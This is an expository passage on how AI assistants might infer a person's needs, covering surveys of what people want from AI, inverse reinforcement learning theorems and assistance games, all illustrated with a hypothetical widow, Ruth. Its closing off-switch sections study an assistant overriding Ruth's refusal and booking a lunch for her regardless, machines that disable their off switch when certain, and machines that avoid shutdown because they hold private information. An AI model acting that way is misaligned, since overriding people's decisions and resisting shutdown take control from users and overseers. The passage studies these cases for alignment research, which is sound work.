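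During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude's users to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews from 159 countries. Claude also sorted each person's main wish into a category. The most common was doing better work (19 per cent), followed by personal growth or emotional well-being (14 per cent) and help with managing daily life (14 per cent).

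The interviewer then asked what the wish would make possible, and the answers often changed. People who had asked for automated e-mail said they wanted time with their families. This looks like Thomson's distinction between a desire and the interest behind it, and it suggests that one follow-up question can reveal a good deal. But the second answer may not be the true one, because asking people about their deeper hopes invites answers that sound more admirable.

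*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses the few sentences of instructions that 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries each wrote for an AI system. Almost half (49 per cent) asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. People meant different things by truthfulness, however. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, and others stressed that they wanted knowledge even if it is unpopular. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent were for it and 33 per cent against.

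None of the 1,500 respondents asked for a sense of belonging, self-respect or meaning in life. That doesn't mean people can do without these, because the respondents were writing answers of about 40 words on how a chatbot should behave, and they may look for belonging elsewhere. A list of what people want from AI is therefore a poor guide to what they need, although it helps show what they would accept from a machine. The percentages are also approximate, because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately.

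The third survey asked directly about acceptance. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. People were most willing to accept AI as a companion, followed by mental-health adviser, children's teacher and, last, doctor. Neuroscience News reports that 45 per cent worldwide would accept it as a doctor and three quarters as "a companion and a friend". But the survey statement described an AI companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks", which could mean a diary, so agreeing with it doesn't show that someone would accept a machine as a friend.

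Yankouskaya and colleagues found that loneliness was only weakly linked to accepting an AI companion. Trust in online information was the best predictor for all four roles, so willingness to use such a companion may reflect trust in the internet more than a need for company. Countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points after adjustment for people's attitudes and moods. Their data date from the summer of 2023, when few people had much experience of AI assistants, so the order of the roles is probably more useful today than the percentages. *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study of more than 35,000 people in 35 nations, which links acceptance to feelings of competence and autonomy, with patterns that vary by region. In more recent figures from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), 52 per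 cent of respondents worldwide report some excitement about AI companionship, against 42 per cent in the United States.

The same person is often on both sides of this division. In the interviews, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. One bereaved woman told Anthropic that Claude had unlimited patience with her grief, and that she had had no friends or family to confide in since her mother's death. A user in South Korea turned to Claude when a friendship became strained, and blamed that choice for losing the friend. Ruth's experience could turn out like either of theirs, and an assistant might not be able to tell which in the first month.

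People also disagree about how firmly an assistant should push back. In the instructions people wrote, 18 per cent objected to an AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Among Anthropic's interviewees, 12 per cent complained that AI is too restrictive or paternalistic, while 11 per cent worried that it is too agreeable. The interviewees had to describe their hopes before their fears. They already used Claude, so the sample excludes people who tried an assistant and gave it up, or who would never use one.

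### From an association to a need

All these surveys record what people report, and as McLeod argued, a feeling is at most evidence of a need. One of the two relationship questions in *The Global Flourishing Study* asks whether people's relationships are "as satisfying as I would want them to be". If Ruth has concluded that nobody wants a widow at the table and has stopped hoping for more, she can truthfully answer 9. The question measures the gap between what she has and what she wants, and an adaptive preference closes that gap by lowering what she wants rather than improving what she has.

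Questionnaires also limit what researchers can find. A form with nine questions about three needs can show that one of them is unimportant, but not that people have a fourth. None of these lists includes the personal needs that Fardell describes, such as Ruth's commitment to a year of mourning. *The Global Flourishing Study* counts the ability to give up happiness now for greater happiness later as part of flourishing. Many people would agree, but this definition gives a lower score to someone who prizes spontaneity.

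A correlation with happiness also doesn't prove that something is a need. Company may make people happier, but happy people also find it easier to make friends, and some respondents give high marks to everything. Luxuries can correlate with life satisfaction without being needs. A need can also show no correlation. Everyone needs air, but a survey would show no link between air and happiness, because nobody who answers is short of it. Something similar may have weakened the result for relatedness in the first Belgian and Chinese study, where most students already felt close to others.

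Following the same people over time helps show which change came first. *Cohort update* describes the second and third waves of *The Global Flourishing Study*, which surveys the same participants repeatedly. If people lose contact with friends before their well-being falls, it is more plausible that company affects well-being, though an illness could still have caused both changes.

### A starting assumption about Ruth

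Survey data can give a system a *prior* for a new user, meaning the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence about that person. The data support more confidence about what people need than about how to meet those needs. Ruth almost certainly needs some close relationships. It is much less certain which satisfiers suit her, so the prior should be spread widely over calls, lunches, choir and church. People differ so much on whether they would accept company from a machine that the system should simply ask her.

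An accurate average can still mislead a designer about an individual widow. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, widowed people had an average flourishing score of 7.17, compared with 7.34 for married people, and in 6 of the 22 countries widowed people reported the best relationships of any group. These figures may understate the effect of losing a spouse, because the widowed group mixes people bereaved last month with people bereaved decades ago, and flourishing tends to rise with age.

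The gap is also tiny compared with the differences between individuals. In the United Kingdom the standard deviation, which is how far a person typically is from the average, is 1.68. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen widowed person will score higher than a randomly chosen married one about 47 times in 100. The system can therefore infer almost nothing about how Ruth is doing from the fact that she is a widow.

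Her own answers should therefore count for much more. The standard way to combine the two is

estimate = w × (Ruth's score) + (1 − w) × (group average), with w = s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the spread between people and e is the typical error in measuring one person. If Ruth scores 4 and e is 1, then w is 0.74 and the estimate is 4.8. Now suppose that she answers no questions and the system has to guess her score from her diary, with an e of 5. Then w drops to 0.10 and the estimate rises to about 6.9, close to the average for all widowed people. The less Ruth communicates, the more ordinary she looks, although her silence may be the very thing to worry about.

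The average effect of company can mislead in the same way. Suppose regular lunches raise well-being by one point for 70 of every 100 mourners and lower it by one point for the other 30. A survey would show an average gain of 0.4 points, and a system that relied on it would urge all of them to have lunches. The system would have to learn how Ruth feels after seeing people to find out whether she is one of the 30, perhaps by asking her the day after her sister's next visit.

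## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

An assistant that guesses how Ruth is doing from two months of diary entries will often guess wrong, and a longer record would not fully solve the problem. Researchers have studied an ideal case in which the system is given a person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation they could face. Even then, the system could not infer a good deal about the person.

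### Ambiguity that does little harm

If all of Ruth's rewards doubled, or each rose by five points, she would have no reason to choose differently. Her behaviour therefore can't show the scale or the zero point of her reward function. This rarely matters to an assistant that serves only her, because the order of her options stays the same, but it would matter to one that had to weigh her gain against her sister's loss.

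A less obvious ambiguity involves time. Let γ be the weight Ruth gives to next week's rewards compared with this week's, say 0.95. Someone could add 950 points to her reward for going to the lunch club and take away 1,000 points the week after. On the day of the lunch, the later loss counts as 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so the two cancel and she behaves as before. In general, R and R′ produce the same behaviour if

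R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next situation and h gives any number you like to each situation. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is essentially the only ambiguity left if people choose by the usual noisy model and the system knows both γ and what each action leads to.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists have worked on the same problem for decades. They commonly solve it by assuming that one option in every situation has a known value, such as zero for staying at home. If that assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

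Watching the person in more environments is a safer remedy. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, provided actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. For example, Ruth's choices during a month at her sister's might show whether she dislikes lunches or dislikes coming home to an empty house afterwards.

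Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for the Boltzmann model the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the person chooses as the model assumes and the machine uses the reward in the same environment where it learned it. The learned reward then ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. If actions come to have different consequences, this guarantee no longer holds, and the learned reward can be as far from the true one as Skalse and Abate's measure allows. The death of Ruth's husband changed the consequences of nearly everything she does, so years of older data about her may be less useful than they seem.

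Inverse reinforcement learning can still work very well. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers mostly know what they want from a route and choose accordingly, so a simple model of human behaviour causes few errors there. It is much less clear that a new widow, for example, knows how she wants to spend the coming year.

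### A person as a planner and a reward

All these results take for granted some rule that turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system can learn without one. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function. The planner p is a function that takes in a reward function and gives out a policy, so it is a human model in the most general form. It covers all of the person's reasoning, ignorance and bias. A pair fits the person if

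p(R) = π,

where π is the policy the system has observed. The system knows π and has to work out both p and R.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So even if we knew everything Ruth would do, we could not rule out any reward function.

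Armstrong and Mindermann then pick out three pairs that fit any policy but explain nothing:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

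The second pair makes every slip of the tongue a success, and the third makes a person's whole life one long mistake.

A machine that has to act in this state of ignorance can do badly. Its regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved under the person's true reward function and the result it got. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret. Suppose the assistant must accept or decline an invitation for Ruth, and the value of each option to her may be anywhere between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the assistant picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other strategy has a lower maximum expected regret.

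This bound comes from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on machines with faulty reward signals. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS, one reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) saw little new in this part of the paper. The bound is also about the worst case, which may be very unlikely. A designer could reasonably ignore people who always choose what is worst for them, because hardly anyone is like that, but this is already an assumption about planners that the designer didn't get from π.

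### Four explanations of Ruth's refusals

Ruth declines every invitation. At least four pairs predict this equally well:

| Ruth as | Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational lover of solitude | Picks the best option | High for quiet evenings | Keep people away |
| A perfectly irrational lover of company | Always picks the worst option | High for company | Fill her diary |
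| Someone with no values | Declines regardless of the reward | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| A grieving person who values company | Picks what looks best, but expects every lunch to go badly | High for company | Help her back into company |

More refusals can't separate them. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by

P(observation | first explanation) / P(observation | second explanation).

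The refusal is equally likely under both explanations, so this ratio is 1. If the assistant starts out thinking grief is three times as likely as a love of solitude, it will still think so after a thousand refusals.

Scientists often accept such ties. The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity, but engineers can use either and get the same answer. Ties between preferences matter more, because a machine that acts on the reward will do different things in the four rows of the table. A comment on the essay gives a more harmful example. People who try heroin tend to want more of it, so a machine could infer that everyone wants heroin and that not having tried it is a mistake.

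A new kind of observation can refute a particular version of an explanation. Suppose a friend picks Ruth up for lunch, she stays until four, and the next week she makes her own way there. If she simply loved solitude, she would have stayed at home. But perhaps she loves solitude and also hates to disappoint her friend. The first theorem guarantees that some such repair is always available, whatever she does. Most people would find this one far-fetched and would probably say that Ruth likes company. The obvious next step is to teach the machine to avoid far-fetched explanations.

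### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Occam's razor is the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a thing. Their main result is that applying the razor does not pick out the sensible pair.

Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's whole policy is a million bits long. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any pair that fits her into that policy, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The three empty pairs come close to this minimum because each consists of her policy and a few short instructions, such as "set every reward to zero".

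A sensible pair has to contain more, because it must reproduce everything Ruth does and also identify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would need to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. For Ruth, it would include how much grief lowers her expectations of lunches, choir practice and phone calls. Her policy doesn't determine these amounts, since people from different cultures judge the same behaviour differently and one person may change their mind if the questions are reordered.

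A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit it needs. If the explanation in which Ruth is grieving needs just 50 more bits than the one in which she has no values, the prior makes it about a million billion times less likely.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner and reward function (p, R) fit a person's behaviour, so does the pair with both reversed, and the instruction to reverse them is very short. An explanation in which the person loves company is therefore about as simple as one in which they hate it and the planner has changed to match.

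The part about the sensible pair is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with arguments about human judgment. A NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft objected that they had not justified their assumption that the sensible pair is complex, and had put no upper limit on the length of the "short" instructions. After reading their response, the reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing. The objection about length still matters, because the razor would favour the sensible pair if writing down the empty pairs took more bits than writing down all our judgments about Ruth's mistakes. That seems unlikely, since the empty pairs need only a few basic operations and the judgments cover a whole life.

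The result also depends on the programming language. The theorem would be false in a language designed so that the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Switching languages changes lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign are short. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", but a designer who chose a language because it made sensible accounts of people short would be building a view about people into the choice of language.

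They also considered other ways to measure simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three empty pairs, but still allows equally empty pairs that split the complexity between the two.

### How people manage it

An obvious reply is that people do what the theorem seems to rule out. Ruth's sister can often tell what Ruth wants, Ruth often agrees that her sister is right, and her sister can use what she knows to predict what Ruth will do next.

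Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they did not get from observation alone. Ruth's sister assumes that people mostly do what they expect to be good for them, and that someone who cries after a phone call is unhappy. Two people who start from similar assumptions will usually reach similar conclusions about a third person.

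So a designer can give a machine the assumptions that people already use. This often happens unplanned. A programmer who adjusts an assistant until its readings of mourners look right builds their own ideas about mourning into it. That is fine where nearly everyone agrees, as they do about someone who pulls a hand away from a hot stove. It is more questionable in Ruth's case, because people disagree about whether mourners should be left alone. Shared assumptions also come from ordinary human situations, so they may be a poor guide to a life that a machine has largely arranged. Bayesian models of people express such assumptions as explicit probabilities, so others can at least see and dispute them.

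### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a more hopeful argument. People care about many things that they never show in their behaviour. Almost nobody has demonstrated a dislike of scorpions in the bedroom, for example, but we can safely attribute one to a complete stranger. We can do this because values support one another. People want to stay healthy, a scorpion threatens that, and so they don't want the scorpion. Someone who gets a flu vaccination probably wants to avoid flu, and will probably want other things that prevent it.

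On this account, the value V(o) of an outcome o is the value it has in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they care about. If Ruth cares only about whether a weekly lunch keeps her from becoming isolated, its value is

V(lunch) = V(isolated) × [P(isolated | lunch) − P(isolated | no lunch)],

with the value of not being isolated set at zero. Suppose isolation is worth −50 to her and she believes the lunch would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. The lunch is then worth −50 × (0.1 − 0.2) = 5 points. An assistant that knows how much she dreads isolation could work this out even if she had never been to a lunch.

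This improves on a plain list of rewards, which would record that Ruth values lunches but not why. It could also help with a new situation, such as a bereavement group that Ruth has never heard of. However, de Font-Reaulx presents it as a way to extend known values to new cases, and treats the fact that many values fit the same behaviour as a separate problem. The structure does not solve that second problem. If every value in Ruth's network changed sign, all the equations would still hold, and a planner that always chose the worst option would produce the same refusals. The assistant still needs a starting point, such as the assumption that she would rather not be isolated.

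It also needs to know what she believes. If Ruth thinks that lunches make no difference to her risk, the formula gives them a value of zero, even if she is wrong. Using the example of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless, de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should go by what someone wants or by what they would want if their beliefs were accurate. Beliefs are also hard to infer from behaviour. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an agent's behaviour only partly reveals how it believes the world works, which limits predictions about what it will do when circumstances change.

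### Speech and brain data

The theorem is about behaviour, so perhaps the assistant should listen to Ruth or, one day, look at her brain. Either would add evidence that her diary lacks.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof of why new kinds of evidence matter. Suppose two possible Ruths would leave exactly the same archive of messages, but only one would prefer to have her invitations declined. Any procedure that relies on the archive alone must be wrong at least half the time about one of them, however long the archive is. Direct statements of preference can separate the two if they are reliable. But in the framework of planners and rewards, speaking is another of Ruth's actions, so "I want to be left alone" could be an accurate report, politeness, or a forecast distorted by grief. Treating it as an accurate report is a normative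 assumption, though often a very good one.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an invented poker game to discuss looking inside the mind. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is betting with great confidence, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

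That works only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really stands for the chance of winning, and variables in the brain aren't labelled. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever Ruth thinks about the lunch club, but they would have to decide whether it represents dread, longing or a memory of her husband. They would probably do so by comparing it with what she says and does, which again requires assumptions. Still, an explanation that has to fit her words, choices and brain activity leaves less room for reasonable doubt than one that only has to fit her diary.

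### How wrong a human model may be

Since assumptions are unavoidable, we need to know how accurate they must be. *Misspecification* means that the truth is not among the hypotheses a system considers, and every usable model of human choice is misspecified to some extent. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study whether a slightly wrong model leads to an only slightly wrong reward function.

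Some errors are harmless. A designer who misjudges β, the reliability of Ruth's choices in the Boltzmann model, will misjudge how strongly she prefers to stay in but will still rank her options correctly.

An error in the discount factor γ can be much worse. In the earlier example, going to lunch earned 950 points and led to a loss of 1,000 points a week later. A system that assumes γ = 0.95 can't detect this pattern in Ruth's behaviour, so it might include the pattern in her reward function by accident. If her true γ is 0.96, the later loss counts as 960 and the pattern comes to −10 points, which could outweigh a real preference for lunch worth 2 or 3 points. Larger numbers would make the error larger, however close the two values of γ are. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ, or any error about what actions lead to, allows the inferred reward to be nearly unrelated to the true one.

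They also show that no human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee a good inference if the observed policy is slightly off. One reason is that opposite preferences can produce nearly the same behaviour. Someone who slightly likes lunches might accept 51 invitations in 100, and someone who slightly dislikes them might accept 49, so a tiny counting error would make one look like the other.

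These theorems show that large errors are possible, not that they are common. Their measure of distance also ignores how strong a preference is, so confusing a faint liking with a faint dislike counts as a complete failure, although Ruth would hardly care. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out strange reward functions in advance might avoid some of the trouble, as long as the true one is not excluded. This needs care with a mourner, because a pleasant lunch followed by a terrible week fits the pattern that causes the trouble and is an ordinary experience of grief.

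### Bias, attention and learning

Work from 2026 examines particular ways in which people depart from the standard models. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who tries options repeatedly and learns from how they turn out, but may perceive the results wrongly. The observer sees only the choices. Suppose 80 per cent of lunches go well, but grief makes Ruth experience half of the good ones as bad. The share that seem good to her is

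ν = uμ + v(1 − μ) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Here μ is the true share of good lunches, u is the chance that a good lunch seems good to her, and v is the chance that a bad one does. An unbiased person whose lunches really go well 40 per cent of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long we watched. A hedonist might add that she has no bias, because a lunch that feels bad is bad.

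An observer who can intervene is better at detecting some biases. People with confirmation bias discount results that contradict what they already expect. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the observer makes one option fail enough times in a row, an unbiased person will almost certainly abandon it, while a strongly biased one will keep choosing it. To use this test to find out whether Ruth overrates her quiet evenings, the assistant would have to spoil many of them in a row. It would still learn nothing about the fixed bias in the lunch example. Asking Ruth how the evenings went would be kinder, but the model deliberately excludes such feedback, partly because a system that learns from it may come to reinforce her bias.

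Ratings have a similar weakness. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes a rater's choice between two replies by

log-odds of choosing the first reply = η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would see after careful thought, β is now the amount of attention, and η is a default, such as a liking for long answers. For any set of rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the ratings exactly. If raters split evenly between a reply that confirms all of Ruth's refusals and one that asks about her sister's invitation, they may think the replies are equally good, or they may not have noticed that the sister is Ruth's last regular contact.

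Differences in attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, reply A is better than B and B is better than C, and most raters choose correctly in every pair. But they pay far more attention when comparing B with C, so B beats C by a wide margin, while A beats B and C only narrowly. The standard Bradley-Terry model then ranks B above A. More ratings of the same kind would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong order, though response times and eye movements might show where raters had paid attention.

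People also change as they learn, and Ruth is still learning how to live alone. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, compare two assumptions about such a person. The weaker one is that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then learn which option is best for them, but not how much better it is than the others. The stronger one is that the person follows the Boltzmann model and their estimates of the rewards become accurate. How often they pick each option then also reveals the size of the differences. Under the weaker assumption, the assistant might learn that Ruth likes Sunday calls best but never learn how much she would mind losing the lunch club.

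### From preferences to needs

Even if a system overcame all this and identified exactly what Ruth prefers, it would not have identified what she needs. That also requires a standard of harm and knowledge of what causes what, and her policy contains neither. Her policy would show everything she would do if she became isolated, but not whether isolation would damage her health or how much damage counts as serious.

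Needs are easier to infer than preferences in one respect, though. The doctor in McLeod's dialysis example can rely on blood tests and on what happened to other patients, without knowing what this patient wants or how well they reason, so the theorems about planners and rewards don't apply to that inference. The theorems matter more for the need for company, since much of the evidence that loneliness harms people comes from people's reports about themselves. They matter most for the personal needs that Fardell describes. Asking whether Ruth's year of mourning is a deep commitment or a mood that distorts her choices amounts to asking whether it belongs in R or in p.

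Beliefs about needs can also supply some of the missing assumptions. If a designer accepts the survey finding that nearly everyone needs some close relationships, it becomes very unlikely that nothing matters to Ruth. If the designer also assumes that people choose sensibly more often than not, they can rule out the possibility that she is perfectly irrational. Ruth could still either love solitude or love company and be grieving, because even someone who loves solitude may need a little company and get enough of it from her sister. To distinguish these two possibilities, the designer needs a specific assumption about how, and how strongly, grief changes what people choose.

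## Formal models of uncertainty about what people are like

If a designer doesn't know how grief changes people's choices, the system can give each of several theories of human nature a probability and revise those probabilities as it learns more about Ruth. How much this helps depends on where the theories enter the model.

### Where a theory of human nature enters

A view of what people are like can enter a formal model as a prior over reward functions, such as one that gives more weight to reward functions that favour company. It can also enter through the human model, or planner p, for instance as the assumption that mourners expect social occasions to go worse than they do. And it can enter as a standard of what is good for a person, such as pleasure, getting what one wants, or having friends.

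The first two appear together in Bayes' rule:

P(R, p | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, p) × P(R, p)

The left side is the joint posterior, the probability of each combination of reward function and planner after the system has watched the person. Suppose Ruth refuses an invitation, and that beforehand a designer thought it 75 per cent likely that she values company and, independently, 50 per cent likely that grief makes her refuse invitations whether or not she values company.

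| Ruth's reward | Her planner | Before the refusal | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values company | Chooses well | 37.5% | 0% |
| Values company | Grief makes her refuse | 37.5% | 60% |
| Prefers solitude | Chooses well | 12.5% | 20% |
| Prefers solitude | Grief makes her refuse | 12.5% | 20% |

The refusal eliminates the first row. The other three rows predict it equally well, so their probabilities stay in the 3 : 1 : 1 ratio the designer chose, however often she refuses. The system now assigns an 80 per cent probability to grief controlling Ruth's choices, although a contented recluse would behave the same way.

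A second designer might think grief has this effect on only 10 per cent of mourners. Other things equal, that designer's system would assign a 23 per cent probability to Ruth valuing company, instead of 60 per cent. Studies of other mourners could bring the two designers closer to agreement, though researchers would need their own assumptions to tell which mourners had chosen badly. Each designer's prior must also include an assumption about how strong Ruth's preferences are, because her choices alone don't distinguish the strength of her preferences from how reliably she acts on them.

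The standard of what is good for a person is further out of reach. Call it G. Once R and p are fixed, Ruth behaves the same way whichever standard is correct, so

P(behaviour | R, p, G) = P(behaviour | R, p).

If the designer's belief about G doesn't depend on R or p, nothing Ruth does will change it.

### Assistance games

So far the system only watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this wastes people's ability to teach. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible gives a robot a poor lesson in making coffee. It would be better to explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is, while the robot asks what the buttons do. They therefore treat the person and the machine as two players in what researchers now call an *assistance game*:

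1. Chance draws a parameter θ, which fixes the person's reward function, from a prior that both players know.
2. The person learns θ, and the machine does not.
3. In each round, both players see the situation, act, and see what the other did.
4. Both receive the same reward, which is the person's own.

Because the person and the machine share the reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the machine learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies depends only on the current situation and the machine's posterior over θ, so the machine doesn't need to store the history that led to that posterior.

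In their small example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.48, she slightly prefers staples. Considering only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot infers that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ruth could do something similar by going to her granddaughter's wedding. The afternoon might be hard, but going would show the assistant that she isn't refusing people in general.

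Such lessons work only if the machine interprets them as the person intends. The optimal solution assumes the two players have coordinated perfectly before the game begins, which Ruth and her assistant have not done.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows why teaching matters even if people never make mistakes. Suppose Ruth accepts a visit from her sister. If she wants only family, this is her single best option. If she wants company of any kind, the visit and the lunch club are equally good, and she would pick the visit half the time. An assistant that began with even odds can now be only two thirds sure that she wants just family:

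0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½) = ⅔

In the paper's solution, the person considers what the machine will infer from their choices, and the machine expects them to do so. Under certain conditions, one round of this reasoning is enough to find an optimal solution to the whole game.

Assistance games are hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. It also removes the requirement that the person be rational. In the paper's larger problems, the person's best strategy was still to teach the AI. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales much further, to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

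An assistant built on a language model has a different problem, because nobody can list what Ruth might care about. The language model could supply the prior, since it has learned from a great deal of writing by and about people. But the theory of human nature in that prior would be whatever the model had picked up from that writing and from later training, and designers would find it much harder to inspect than a table with four rows.

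### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also give a machine a reason to let people overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or forbid it. Let U be the value of the action to the person, which the machine doesn't know. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth 0. A rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

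E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

This holds because max(U, 0) is never smaller than either U or 0. The machine learns about U from the person's decision without losing anything.

Suppose Ruth's assistant thinks a weekly lunch would help her (+10) with probability 0.6 and harm her (−10) with probability 0.4. Booking it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Ruth decides and always judges correctly, she accepts only when the lunch would help, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

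Now suppose she misjudges with probability e, so that she sometimes refuses a lunch that would help and sometimes accepts one that would harm. Letting her decide is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the assistant believes Ruth is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, it books the lunch whatever she says.

The figure is 40 per cent because that is the assistant's own chance of being wrong if it books the lunch. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the assistant defers to Ruth only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it became 95 per cent sure that lunches help, she would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time to keep control of her diary.

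So the assistant's belief about human competence determines whether it defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Few people would disagree, but in this model Ruth and the toddler differ only in the size of e.

The direction of Ruth's mistakes also matters. Under the three explanations left in the table after the first is ruled out, she refuses every lunch, whether or not it would do her good. Suppose lunches help her exactly when she values company. Letting her decide is then worth 0. For the first designer's assistant, booking the lunch is worth 2, so it books it. For the second designer's assistant, which is only 23 per cent sure that she values company, booking is worth −5.4, so it leaves her alone. The assistants have seen the same refusals but do opposite things because their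 designers disagree about grief.

For a machine whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the advantage of waiting over the best alternative as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(correction).

E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the chance that they overrule the machine's best guess. If the person's decisions had nothing to do with U, the first term would be zero, and waiting could only make the outcome worse.

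An assistant made very unsure of everything would defer a great deal, but it would be less useful because it would ignore good evidence about what people want. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of options the assistant has.

Later papers test how far the result extends. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two yes-or-no uncertainties, what the person prefers and whether they will act rationally, much as in Ruth's example. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that if people are imperfectly rational, a machine with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

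Private information weakens the result even for perfectly rational people. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a machine that knows things the person doesn't will sometimes avoid being switched off. Ruth's assistant might know from its messages that the lunch club has arranged a quiet table for her, and expect her to refuse only because she doesn't know this. The assistant could address this by telling her. Garber and colleagues prove that more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but a limited amount can make the machine defer less.

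### When the model is wrong

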